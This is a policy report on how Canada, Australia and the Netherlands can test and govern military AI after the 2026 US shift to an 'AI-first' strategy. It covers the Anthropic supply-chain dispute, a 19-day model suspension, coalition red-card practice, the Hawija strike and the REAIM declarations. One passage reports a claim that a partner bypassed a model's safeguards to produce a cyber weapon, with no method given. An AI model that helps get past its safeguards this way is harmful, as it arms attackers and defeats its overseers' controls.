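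After the change, the ministry can keep its tests of the log, the network security and the approval steps, along with its counting rules and stored scenes. It can no longer use the old error rates. It also can't use most of the trials with operators, because crews who learned when to doubt the old model have to learn again with the new one. Repeating 299 flights in each of three kinds of weather at C$2,000 per flight would cost nearly C$1.8 million. The ministry could instead run the new model on recordings of the earlier flights for a small fraction of that, as long as it owns the recordings and no supplier has trained on them. It would still need a few new flights to check the camera, the connections and the crew.

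Wei and Shu present their design as an argument and report no experiment. They also keep the workings of their method secret, so a buyer couldn't inspect it, just as it can't inspect a commercial model. The general principle could be applied without their version, but it requires having a second model ready. A replacement that nobody has tested in snow is no use when the first supplier leaves, and keeping two models tested means paying for most of the checks twice after each round of updates. A small force could keep a second model only for the few functions that affect attacks, and accept a slower manual method for the rest.

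For that reason, a ministry that wants models it can replace should probably collect its test scenes and staff tasks before it builds the interface. The Dutch integration unit, which Boswijk plans for a later phase, could start with that work now, while it can still measure Palantir's software.

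## The change in US policy in 2026 and what it does to allied standards

A country that copies an ally's rule into its own policy keeps the rule even if the ally later drops it. A country that relies on the ally to update a checklist, run tests or supply a model is more exposed to changes in the ally's policy. Canada, Australia and the Netherlands depend on the United States in both ways. In 2026 the United States changed its policy on military AI, and the effects show which borrowed standards last.

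### American policy before the change

In February 2020 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has called the Department of War since September 2025, adopted five ethical principles for AI that NATO's list resembles. In 2023 the department released its Responsible AI Toolkit and revised Directive 3000.09, which requires that commanders and operators of autonomous weapons can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive also requires senior officials to review many of these weapons before development starts and again before forces use them.

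Allies had reason to expect this approach to last, because the first Trump administration adopted the principles and the Biden administration kept them. But the principles, the toolkit and the directive are all department policy, so the department's leaders can change them without asking Congress.

The Pentagon's operational test office has a firmer legal basis, since Congress created it by statute in 1983. The army, navy and air force run most weapons trials themselves, while the office approves test plans for major programmes and reports to Congress on whether the weapons work. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office's staff cut from 94 to 46. The trials continue, but the office has about half as many people to check whether they are demanding enough. Foreign buyers of the F-35 have also learned about faults in the aircraft from the office's public reports. If its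 reports on AI systems become shorter or less frequent, allies will lose one of the few independent accounts of American test results.

### What the January 2026 strategy changes

In the strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, Hegseth ordered the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. The six-page text neither repeals nor mentions the 2020 principles or Directive 3000.09. It uses the phrase "responsible AI" only in a heading, which replaces "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism". The paragraph under that heading rules out models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with truthful answers and requires models without usage policies that could limit lawful military applications. According to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026), Hegseth said that month that a core part of the phrase's new meaning is "objectively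 truthful AI capabilities employed securely".

This description omits reliability and governability, the two old principles that lead most directly to measurements. The strategy does order a new benchmark for "model objectivity" and makes it a primary criterion for purchases. That benchmark might show whether a language model slants its answers about politics, but it would not measure whether a drone misses trucks in snow.

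Officials had 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. That language lets the customer use the service in any way the law allows, even if the supplier would have preferred restrictions. American forces' legal obligations are narrower than Dutch ones on some weapons. A use that the American contract permits could therefore be illegal for a Dutch unit with the same software. If the supplier has removed its restriction from the product, the Dutch ministry has to add its own restriction.

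The strategy also states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend. The statement bears on which systems officials should accept, but it doesn't set a maximum error rate. An American official can still reject a drone that misses 12% of vehicles in snow, but now has to argue against a written presumption that delay is worse. Monthly reports to the department's leaders reinforce that presumption because they must cover how fast the main projects deploy AI, while the strategy doesn't require a similar report on error rates.

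A new Barrier Removal Board meets every month and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. The strategy directs officials to eliminate "blockers to" a list of activities that includes certification and test and evaluation. Taken literally, the phrase means whatever slows testing down, such as a shortage of test ranges. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that testing rules also count as blockers. On either reading, the Board can waive most of the American safety rules that allies have studied, because few of them are in statute. There is little public information about what it has waived so far.

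One order in the strategy should help allies. Programme managers must make suppliers document their interfaces well enough for another company to connect a component without the main contractor's help. The law firm Holland & Knight's guide for contractors, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, predicts that this will increase pressure on companies to disclose such details. The Dutch ministry wants to build its future decision-support system from separate components, so it would benefit if suppliers sold the same documented products abroad.

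The strategy leaves the rules on human control unclear. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) points out that the strategy doesn't explicitly rescind the department's long-standing preference for human control over autonomous weapons. Commanders may therefore interpret that preference differently or ignore it. An ally that reads only the published directive can't tell which interpretation an American unit follows.

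President Trump has given similar instructions in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. The memorandum calls for faster military adoption of the most advanced models and for protecting them from Chinese influence, according to *Europeanising NATO*, a November 2026 brief on AI from the International Centre for Defence and Security (ICDS), an Estonian think tank.

### What Congress still requires

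The Barrier Removal Board can't waive an act of Congress, and the defence act of December 2025 adds several requirements for testing and oversight. Section 1533 requires the department to create a framework for assessing AI, with testing procedures, security requirements and "compliance with ethical principles", and then to apply it to all its major AI systems. Other sections give Congress more information about the legal analysis behind autonomous weapons and require the intelligence agencies to set testing standards according to risk.

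In February 2026 Kraus predicted that the framework would focus less on safety than the text of the law suggests, because the officials who have to write it also have to follow the January strategy. The department could, for example, require a test for ideological slant and a security check but say little about performance in bad weather. Congress also sent a mixed message, since section 218 of the same act creates an alternative testing route to "enhance agility" for new software programmes.

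There is no public sign yet that the department has finished the framework or used it to assess any system, though this may only be because the work takes time. If the department publishes the framework, Canada could adopt it as a process standard, much as it could adopt the assurance framework by Kapusta and colleagues. The assessment results for individual systems would be more valuable, but Kraus's account of the act does not include a right for allies to see them.

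### The dispute over Anthropic's limits

The "any lawful use" clause soon led to a dispute with Anthropic, the maker of Claude, which had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the court's opinion, recounts that Anthropic relaxed its terms for national security customers but still prohibited them from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". On 24 February 2026 Hegseth demanded that the company accept all lawful uses within three days. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

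Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal designations, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down one designation and called it "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear that case. The court had not ruled on that request by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely.

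None of this forbids a Canadian or Dutch ministry to use Claude, but the designation also covers defence contractors' work for the Pentagon. Suppose an American company sells the same planning software, with Claude inside, to the US Army and the Australian Army. It has to replace Claude for the US Army, its larger customer, and may not want to maintain a second version for the Australians. They would then have a new model in the same interface, and their error rates for the old model would no longer apply. No such case is publicly known, but this is a likely result for any ally that buys a standard American product.

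Holland & Knight suggests that suppliers may instead need separate versions of their products, because the Pentagon's demands conflict with common commercial safeguards. An ally would then need to know which version it was buying. American military test results would apply to the version without the commercial restrictions, and results from civilian customers would apply to the version with them. A buyer that confused the two could misjudge how often the model refuses requests or how it responds when an operator makes a dangerous one.

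Anthropic's two prohibitions also show why an ally shouldn't treat a supplier's usage policy as its own safety standard. As the court's opinion describes it, the ban on mass surveillance protected Americans but didn't mention Canadians, Australians or the Dutch. The ban on lethal autonomous warfare was much closer to Canada's own human-in-the-loop rule. But Anthropic wrote the terms and could change them, as it had already done for its national security customers. Canada would be safer with its rule in its contracts, where a dispute in Washington can't remove it.

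### Nineteen days without two models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department issued an export-control order that led Anthropic to suspend its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers. Anthropic had 90 minutes' notice, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). According to Anthropic, the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees, and made no exception for allies. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) calls this the first enforcement of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

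The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, said that a trusted partner had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards and obtain a working cyber weapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the weakness was narrow and had revealed a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Rozenshtein found the legal basis plausible but the facts unclear.

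Anthropic restored access on 1 July, after 19 days. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. If the model or its safeguards changed during those weeks, a foreign user's tests of the earlier version might no longer apply. A ministry halfway through its own evaluation on 12 June would have lost access and might have had to start again in July.

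The loss of access is documented for customers in general, but the public evidence doesn't show that an allied armed force lost a system it was using on operations. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* explains that these models usually stay on servers in the United States and that foreign users can only access their capabilities. A model on an army's own servers is less exposed. For functions that depend on a remote American model, a force needs a slower method it can use for at least 19 days, because it has no assurance that the next interruption will be shorter.

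Washington's control also affects who can test the most advanced models. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that only a few countries, including Britain, could initially evaluate Mythos, while EU institutions openly demanded access. The US government then alternated between export controls and wider access for allies through Project Glasswing. A country without access can't produce its own test evidence, however good its laboratories are. Canada might get some evidence from Britain if Britain's access terms let it share results.

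A new US framework makes the position harder to predict. Under an executive order of June 2026, the US government set up voluntary arrangements for examining advanced models before release. According to the Center for American Progress, a US think tank, the administration finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it. One open question, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026), is whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, an allied ministry may be unable to begin its own tests until after release. Because of the Pentagon's 30-day target for new models, an ally that connects to US systems could encounter a new model in an exercise before its own staff had examined it.

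### Which borrowed standards have moved

The table separates what has happened from what may follow.

| What allies borrowed or relied on | Documented so far | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed principles | NATO's principles and the allies' national versions still apply. | The texts have less influence on American products. |
| The Responsible AI Toolkit and its NATO version | The Pentagon ordered its officials to bring existing AI guidance into line with the new strategy. | Nobody updates the old questions, or the American and NATO versions drift apart. |
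| American test evidence | The operational test office lost half its staff, and a board can waive testing rules that aren't law. | Systems arrive with fewer trials or less detailed results. |
| Suppliers' usage limits | The Pentagon excluded a company that kept two of them. | Other suppliers drop their limits for all customers. |
| Access to remote models | Anthropic withdrew two models for 19 days. | Further interruptions follow, with or without warning. |

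The texts that allies had already agreed on have lasted best. No ally has to amend its policy because Washington changed its own, and Dutch ministers were still citing NATO's principles in May 2026. Australia's March 2026 policy came two months after the Pentagon adopted a strategy with a very different emphasis, yet it implements the Political Declaration that the United States launched in 2023. American support for new texts is less certain, since the United States did not endorse the declaration at the 2026 REAIM summit in A Coruña. The older texts contain little about performance, however, so allies can keep following them without making any drone more reliable.

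The American and NATO teams adapted their versions of the shared toolkit before the change of policy. NATO can keep using its version, but the questions will gradually become outdated. For example, a checklist written mainly for models that stay fixed until the next update might not cover what an agent remembers from earlier tasks. The allies can take over maintaining the toolkit without American consent. A few Canadian and Dutch specialists could add questions about snow, ports or agent memory, at a small cost compared with that of a trial programme.

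Test evidence is much more expensive to replace. Suppose the US Army would previously have run 299 trials of a drone in each of three conditions: clear weather, rain and snow. Under pressure to field the drone quickly, it now tests only in clear weather and leaves units to find out how the drone performs in rain and snow. Canada could still receive the drone with an accurate American report of 299 successful trials. It would have to pay for the snow trials itself and spread their cost over far fewer drones.

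There is no public case yet of an ally receiving an American AI system with less test documentation because of the strategy. The prediction that this will happen is based on incentives, which officials may resist. Army testers have professional reasons to test in snow, and American soldiers will use the same drones in Alaska. Allied buyers should therefore compare new test files with older ones. If a supplier's 2025 file listed results for six kinds of terrain and its 2027 file lists two, the buyer has evidence of a decline and can ask the supplier to explain it before signing.

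### European capacity or American experience

In its November brief, ICDS draws the larger conclusion that European allies must be able to use AI in defence, particularly advanced models, without the United States. According to the brief, many Europeans assumed that US policy would stay within the principles both sides had agreed, and that AI-enabled weapons bought from the United States would keep complying with them, but American policy has taken a different course. ICDS argues that European allies should therefore build an entire European AI ecosystem for defence and deploy military AI faster, but safely and coherently.

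The withdrawal in June supports the argument about access. A September brief on the defence industry, also titled *Europeanising NATO* (2026) and published by the International Centre for Defence and Security, distinguishes countries that import because they can't make something from countries whose suppliers may become unwilling to sell. Dutch dependence on American models once looked like the first problem, but the withdrawal showed that even a supplier in an allied country can become unwilling to sell within an afternoon.

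The argument is weaker on testing, because a European supplier's software needs the same checks as an American one's. European capacity would give the Dutch ministry a supplier that Washington can't easily cut off, and perhaps a better chance of inspecting the product, but the ministry would still have to pay for the snow trials. The benefits would also vary by country. The Netherlands is already discussing a joint development programme with European partners, while Canada would have to negotiate entry. Australia might gain another seller but would have little influence over how Europeans test.

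The case for relying on American experience is that faster fielding produces more evidence. US forces will use new systems earlier and in more places than any ally, and so find faults that no test range would reveal. The January strategy calls for continuous field experimentation, with feedback in days, and an ally that follows quickly could learn from the results before it buys. Delay also carries risks. The International Centre for Defence and Security's *EU Defence Series* (2026) notes that countries that successfully adopt new military technology gain an advantage over those that fall behind, and warns that Europe risks trailing in AI.

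Heavy use doesn't automatically produce good evidence, though. Suppose American drones fly past 10,000 military vehicles in snow and the software misses 1,200 of them, or 12%. Crews seldom notice a vehicle the software hasn't marked. If they report one miss in twenty, headquarters receives 60 reports and might conclude that the miss rate is 0.6%. More flights would add reports without correcting the error. The strategy's measures of success are usage and "mission impact", and a drone can score well on usage while missing 12% of the vehicles below it.

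Analysts could correct the figure by reviewing recordings. If they checked a random sample of 300 of those vehicles, they would expect to find about 36 misses, enough to place the true rate between roughly 8% and 16%. This would cost far less than 300 new flights. However, the strategy doesn't require such a check or commit the United States to sharing the results. Its only sentence about allies concerns how the United States will use their access, capabilities, investments and insights for shared objectives.

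Australia has the best chance of obtaining such samples, because its scientists already exchange models and data with American colleagues through AUKUS. Canada could ask through the five-country test programme, and the Netherlands through its bilateral test agreement, if that is still in force. All three would do better to request a random sample of recordings than a report on how often American units used the software, though they would then have to count the misses themselves.

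## How allied forces operate together under different weapons rules

The change of policy in Washington widens the gap between American and allied rules on military AI, but allies have worked across such gaps for decades. Canada, Australia and the Netherlands joined the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions, and their forces have fought beside those of the United States, which joined neither. Working around these differences takes time and staff and rules out some missions. An ally with the right to refuse a mission may also lack the information to judge whether it should, a problem that matters for military AI too.

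### How a country keeps its own rules in a coalition

A national caveat is a limit a government places on what its forces may do in a shared operation. In the air campaign against Islamic State (ISIS), Australia at first restricted its aircraft to Iraq and extended their missions to Syria only in September 2015, according to Key Military's *Coalition effort*. Planners can easily work around a limit like this because they know in advance which missions to give another country's forces.

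Rules of engagement, the instructions on when troops may use force, also remain national. Members of the coalition followed American procedures for selecting targets, but each decided under its own rules whether to accept a strike. That decision falls to a "red card holder", an officer who can refuse a mission on their country's behalf. *Optimizing Coalition Air Warfare* (Jacobsen and Andersen, 2019) traces how this role developed over two decades of US-led air campaigns. A team of legal and intelligence experts supports the officer, according to Intimacies of Remote Warfare, a research programme at Utrecht University. The lawyers' check of a particular strike is separate from an Article 36 review, which examines a weapon before anyone uses it.

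A red card stops only the aircraft of the country whose officer issues it. The coalition can offer the target to another member or change the plan until the officer agrees. The Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2025), an official Dutch inquiry into one of these strikes, found several refusals during planning but none once an attack was under way. Dutch officers refused to strike a chlorine gas plant because the estimate allowed for civilian deaths, and another target after extra video showed civilians nearby.

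Classification labels determine what allies can read. Marco Criscuolo, a NATO official quoted in The Strategist's *Ukraine shows AI changing how coalitions fight*, says there are five levels, from unclassified to top secret. An intelligence service can also issue a "tearline", a version of a report that gives the substance but leaves out sources and methods. More allies can then read the conclusion, but they can't check how the service reached it.

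These arrangements have drawbacks. The coalition's limit for most of 2015 was zero expected civilian deaths, and a US Air Force official complained that three-quarters of bombing sorties came home without dropping a weapon. The Dutch red card holder worked about 16 hours a day without a day off until reinforcements arrived that May. Responsibility also becomes harder to trace. Defense One's *In Coalition Ops, Civilian Protections Are Only as Strong as the Weakest Link* (2019) quotes a Danish colonel as saying "We prefer to hide in the crowd"; he didn't want anyone to link a particular attack to a Danish plane.

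### Two treaties without the United States

The 1997 Ottawa treaty bans anti-personnel landmines. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter small bomblets, some of which fail to explode and injure people later. Canada, Australia and the Netherlands belong to both treaties and the United States to neither. Both treaties also forbid members to assist anyone in doing what the treaties ban. This raises the question of whether a Canadian crew that refuels an American bomber is assisting in the use of the cluster bombs on board.

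The landmine treaty has no article on joint operations with non-members. When Canada and Australia ratified it, they declared that merely taking part in an operation with a country that uses mines would not count as assistance. The later convention deals with the question in Article 21. As Canadian Pugwash Group's *Canada continuing to fail on cleaning up cluster munitions law* explains, the article has four parts:

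- Members must encourage other states to join.
- They must make their best efforts to discourage non-members from using cluster munitions.
- They may still cooperate militarily with non-members that might use them.
- They may not make, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use the weapons themselves. Nor may they expressly request their use where they have exclusive control over the choice of munitions.

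Canada took a leading part in drafting the article. Sabine Nolke, a senior Canadian foreign ministry official, told a parliamentary committee that because of Canada's security cooperation with the United States, Canada could not have signed or ratified the convention without the article (openparliament.ca).

Canada's *Prohibiting Cluster Munitions Act* (2014) uses the flexibility in Article 21. Under section 11, Canadians in a combined operation may direct an activity that could involve a non-member's cluster munitions, and may help to transport them. Canadians may also request the use of these munitions, unless Canada has exclusive control over the choice of munitions. Australia's 2012 law similarly protects Australians who cooperate with non-members, as long as Australia itself doesn't use, acquire, stockpile or transfer the weapons. It also lets visiting forces from non-members keep cluster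 munitions on bases in Australia.

Critics argued that the Canadian bill permitted far too much. One witness (openparliament.ca) said it went well beyond the convention's text and purpose, and cited an open letter from 26 Canadian scholars. The witness pointed out that negotiators had dropped the word "interoperability" from the article's title, which became "Relations with States not party to this Convention". Another witness (openparliament.ca) objected that the exceptions hardly amounted to "best efforts" to discourage use. Parliament did remove a clause that would have let Canadians on exchange with a foreign force use the weapons themselves.

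Defenders of the bill described Article 21 as a transitional provision that let countries join the convention even if their allies had not (openparliament.ca). That is a good reason to permit joint operations, but a weaker one to permit requests. The article's wording gives Canada some defence, since it forbids requests only in cases of exclusive control, but a government can hardly discourage the use of a weapon while its officers are requesting it.

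A national rule on AI would need a similar clause. Suppose Canada barred its forces from using targeting software that had not passed winter trials. The rule would have to specify whether a Canadian officer in an allied headquarters may relay a target that such software proposed, and whether the officer may ask an ally to run it.

Weapons bans can also lose members. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left the landmine treaty, and Poland's withdrawal was the last to take effect, on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Ukraine says it has suspended the treaty for the duration of the war, but Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty doesn't allow this. In *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines threatens to reverse decades of humanitarian progress*, Overton (2026) warns of the danger to civilians. In October, Estonia's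 parliament lifted a ban on moving anti-personnel mines through the country, as Ukrinform reported in *В Естонії скасували заборону на перевезення протипіхотних мін* (2026). Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention in 2025.

The five countries that withdrew from the landmine treaty all border Russia, and about 160 states remain in it, so the withdrawals are not a general collapse. But they show that a government that feels threatened may abandon even a clearly worded, long-standing ban, and the principles for military AI are vaguer and less binding. The withdrawals also affect countries that stayed. Canada leads NATO's brigade in Latvia, so Canadian engineers may have to work beside a host army that is free to lay mines the treaty forbids them to use.

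### Hawija

On the night of 2–3 June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed a factory in Hawija, Iraq, where ISIS built car bombs. Explosives inside blew up and wrecked the surrounding area. The US military recorded 70 civilian deaths, and the Dutch peace organisation PAX counts at least 85. No AI was involved. The Dutch inquiry, led by the former minister Winnie Sorgdrager, describes how a small ally came to carry out a strike based on information it couldn't check.

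American analysts located the site in December 2014 and watched it until May. Their planners first proposed five 500-pound bombs, but the estimated harm to civilians exceeded the coalition's limit. They switched to one 500-pound bomb and five smaller precision bombs, which reduced the expected number of civilian deaths from a night strike to zero. That estimate didn't account for explosives stored in the building. Under the American method, the commander judges the risk of such secondary explosions.

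Two days before the attack, the coalition asked the Dutch to carry it out. Only the Dutch and the Americans had the smaller bombs, and the Americans were probably busy in Syria. The Dutch red card holder objected to the planned time of 21:00, when people would be outside in the cooler air, and the coalition moved the attack to after midnight. The right to refuse therefore made a difference, but only on a point the officer could judge from the file.

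The file lacked much of the important information. The CIA had noted a risk to the residential neighbourhood next to the site, but the Dutch officers never saw that remark. The ministry received an American investigation report in January 2016 with the passage blacked out, and first read the passage after journalists obtained a fuller version in 2020. The commission doesn't believe that the Americans deliberately kept the remark from the Dutch. The planners may have taken the remark into account when they chose smaller bombs, but the surviving records don't show whether they did.

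The Dutch also could not tell how thoroughly anyone had watched the surroundings, because target files had no consistent entry for observation time. A file from six weeks later, for another car-bomb factory, listed 23 hours of video, while others gave no figure. The commission thinks it very plausible that displaced families were living in Hawija's industrial zone, and that good observation might have revealed them.

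The senior Dutch representative at the US command said the working arrangement was based on trust, and that he would not question the intelligence partners showed him. Five Eyes secrecy rules partly explain this. They had kept the Dutch legal adviser in Jordan, far from the air operations centre in Qatar. But the Americans had partly relaxed the rules for allied lawyers in February 2015, and the adviser did not reach Qatar until the end of June. A Dutch intelligence specialist followed in mid-2016.

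Like the Netherlands, Denmark isn't in the Five Eyes, yet it sent a red card holder, a lawyer and an intelligence officer from the start. When the Danes refused a mission, it was usually because the intelligence officer found the information too weak. The Dutch deputy chief of defence told the commission that a small country never has enough intelligence of its own in such a conflict and never knows what its partners are holding back. That is true, and a Danish officer might also have missed the CIA's remark, but a specialist could have asked how many hours of video there were and what would happen if the explosives went off.

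Ministers also told parliament that a pilot could abort at the last moment. Pilots supporting ground troops sometimes could. In October 2014 a Dutch pilot steered a laser-guided bomb onto empty land after two unidentified vehicles appeared. At Hawija the pilots released their bombs from a distance at night, and five of the six bombs followed satellite coordinates that nobody could change after release. *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (Dutch News, 2025) reports that the inquiry concluded the pilot had no say. A last human check works only if the person making it can see the target and stop the weapon.

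The Netherlands thus had its own rule and the power to refuse, but almost no independent evidence. In March 2025 the government accepted all the commission's recommendations, according to Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike and Lays Out Further Reforms* (2025). It plans to agree letters of intent with regular partners before future operations, on matters such as reports of civilian casualties. It has also promised legal and intelligence expertise for every strike (Just Security). The minister conceded that the country will probably still rely on others for intelligence.

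### A target proposed by an ally's AI

The following case and its figures are hypothetical. A Dutch aircraft is flying in a coalition. An ally's AI system combines drone video, a satellite picture and intercepted radio messages, and proposes a target, a warehouse at the edge of a town that it labels a weapons store with a confidence score of 0.9. The ally's commander approves the target and offers it to the Dutch. The Dutch red card holder receives the coordinates, the type of target, the score and the approval.

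| What the officer needs to know | Why it matters | What the message contains |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Test results apply to one version and its settings. | At most, the name of the system |
| Tested conditions | A model tested on desert camps may mistake a busy grain store for an arms depot. | Nothing |
| Meaning of the confidence score | Somebody must have checked how often scores of 0.9 are right in towns. | The number alone |
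| Human checks | An analyst who looked at the video before seeing the AI's answer adds more than one who merely agreed with it. | An approval, without what the approver examined |

Link 16 messages have fixed fields for an object's position and identity, and for how accurately the sender knows the position. NATO's security labels show who may read a message. As publicly described, neither has a field for an AI model's version or test conditions. A sender could type these as free text, but the receiving software couldn't reliably sort targets by them.

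Intelligence officers have long graded a source's reliability from A to F and a report's credibility from 1 to 6. An informant might earn a B for reliability over several years, but an AI model retrained yesterday has no such record, even if its predecessor did.

Criscuolo suggests that AI could eventually translate between different countries' standards, which would let allies invest less in the standards themselves. But converting an American data field into its Dutch equivalent wouldn't supply a test result that the Americans never entered.

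A rule that looks strict can also fail when information about human checks is missing. The senior Dutch representative recalled that the coalition against ISIS required at least three separate intelligence sources for a target. If three independent sources are each wrong one time in ten, all three will be wrong together only once in a thousand cases. But if the three "sources" are the AI's proposal and two analysts who based their reports on it and repeated its every mistake, all three will be wrong one time in ten, even though the message would still show three sources.

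### Would a test-status label help?

Allies could attach a short, machine-readable label to every target an AI system proposes. The label would give the model version, the conditions it was tested in, the number of trials and errors in each condition, the date the results expire, and what was independently checked. Dutch software could then, for example, block any proposal from a model that had not been tested in towns.

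A label needs figures and a list of known gaps, because the word "tested" alone would be of little use. The coalition's file on Hawija already had something similar. The entry under legal concerns was "None identified at this time", and the entry under collateral concerns covered only the warehouses on either side. An officer could see that planners had considered the question, but not how long they had watched or what their estimate left out.

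Allies that keep exact figures secret could send ranges instead, such as "false marks in towns: below 5%", much as they use tearlines to share intelligence. The Dutch would still have to trust the sender, but they could rely on it less by requesting the original video for a random one in twenty proposals and checking it themselves. Even an accurate label wouldn't show whether the model was right about the warehouse, because it describes only the model's record. With a false-mark rate just below 5%, nearly one proposal in twenty could be wrong.

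The delay depends mostly on how many labels are missing. Suppose the ally's AI proposes 40 targets in a 12-hour shift, and 30 of them have a label that covers the local conditions. The officer spends a minute reading each of those labels and 30 minutes examining the original evidence for each of the other ten targets. This takes five and a half hours, compared with 40 minutes if the officer only glanced at every label and 20 hours if the officer examined the evidence for all 40 targets. With 120 targets in the same mix, it would take 16.5 hours, and the Dutch would need a second officer or finish the shift four and a half hours behind.

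Half an hour matters little for a planned strike like the one on Hawija, which took months to prepare, but it is far too long when soldiers under fire are calling for help. For those urgent cases, the Dutch could decide in advance that a pilot may use an unlabelled proposal as a hint about where to look, but needs a separate identification before attacking.

Writing the label into a NATO standard could take years. The Netherlands could move faster by using the planned letters of intent to agree on the label's fields with one partner at a time. If a partner declines, the Dutch will at least know before the operation that they need enough staff to check that partner's targets in full.

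## International declarations led by middle powers

The Netherlands can agree on the contents of a test label with one partner at a time, but it has also spent years seeking broader rules with dozens of states at once. Since 2023 it has launched a series of international summits on military AI, written two UN resolutions with South Korea and chaired UN talks on autonomous weapons. These efforts are the strongest case that a middle power can set standards independently, because Dutch officials and their partners chose much of the agenda and wrote many of the first drafts. That case depends on whether the texts changed what forces must do before fielding a system.

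### From The Hague to A Coruña

The first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) took place in The Hague in February 2023. South Korea hosted the second in Seoul in September 2024, with the Netherlands as co-host. According to the Dutch government's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2025), a letter to parliament, 61 states endorsed the Seoul text, which covers explainability, traceability, reliability, human involvement and data management. Spain hosted the third summit in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. None of the three summits' texts is legally binding.

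| Summit | Text | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Accounts differ |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 61 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at first, later 45 | No | No |

*The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), published by the Singaporean research institute RSIS, counts China among the states that endorsed the first REAIM text. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dawn, excludes China from the endorsers of both the first and second texts. Both sources report that neither the United States nor China endorsed the third.

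Only 35 of the 85 states at A Coruña signed on the day, and 40 had signed by the time RSIS published its commentary three weeks later. *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) now lists 45, including Australia, Canada and the Netherlands. The fairest comparison is therefore between 45 and Seoul's 61, a drop of about a quarter.

Twenty-four of NATO's 32 members are on the Spanish list. The other eight are Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Poland, Slovakia and the United States. New Zealand is the only other Five Eyes country missing. The list does not include reasons for the absences. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland all border Russia and have left the landmine treaty, which might suggest a general reluctance to accept limits, but Finland left that treaty too and still endorsed the A Coruña text. New Zealand is not hostile to regulation,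 since later in the year it was one of seven states that formally proposed negotiating a binding protocol on autonomous weapons.

Several delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. If she is right, each added detail reduces the number of signatories, and a text with an error limit would have had far fewer. Even so, 24 NATO members signed a text on military AI that the United States had declined to endorse, which shows that allies can agree on such a text without American leadership.

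### What the A Coruña text asks for

The recommendations in REAIM's published text begin with an invitation to "all stakeholders, as applicable", which include companies and universities as well as states. They call for robust TEVV, with test requirements written into policies, doctrine and purchasing procedures. Where appropriate, states should certify systems against requirements proportionate to the intended benefits and risks. States should also link each system to defined uses for which it has been tested and validated.

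That last point is the most useful for a tester. If a Dutch register listed the vehicle-marking drone for daylight searches over open country in clear weather, a snow flight over a town would plainly fall outside the tested uses. But the text doesn't specify how many trials a use requires or how many errors are acceptable. One ministry could demand 299 successful snow trials and another could accept 30, and both could call their requirements proportionate.

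The clause on risk assessment is weaker. States are asked to "consider" assessments of legal, humanitarian and operational risks before deployment, and to update them as systems, surroundings and threats change. A ministry could comply by considering an assessment and deciding it had no time for one. The clause also does not specify which changes should prompt an update.

The wording on training is firmer. States should ensure that operators and those in the chain of command receive appropriate training, including a structured familiarisation phase before operational use, so that they understand a system's limitations as well as its capabilities. Relevant personnel should also take part in development and testing. This wording might allow an hour of slides to count as familiarisation. A better course would show crews 100 marks, ten of them wrong, and record how many of the wrong ones they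 reject.

Auditors could check several of the recommendations, at least in part.

| Recommendation | What an auditor could check | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training before operational use | Whether each operator finished the course before the first mission | Whether operators learned to spot wrong marks |
| Defined uses for each system | Whether flight logs stay within the uses on a register | Whether the tests for those uses were demanding |
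| Audit trails and incident reports | Whether the logs are complete | Errors that nobody noticed |
| Legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons | Whether a review came before entry into service | Whether the reasoning was sound |
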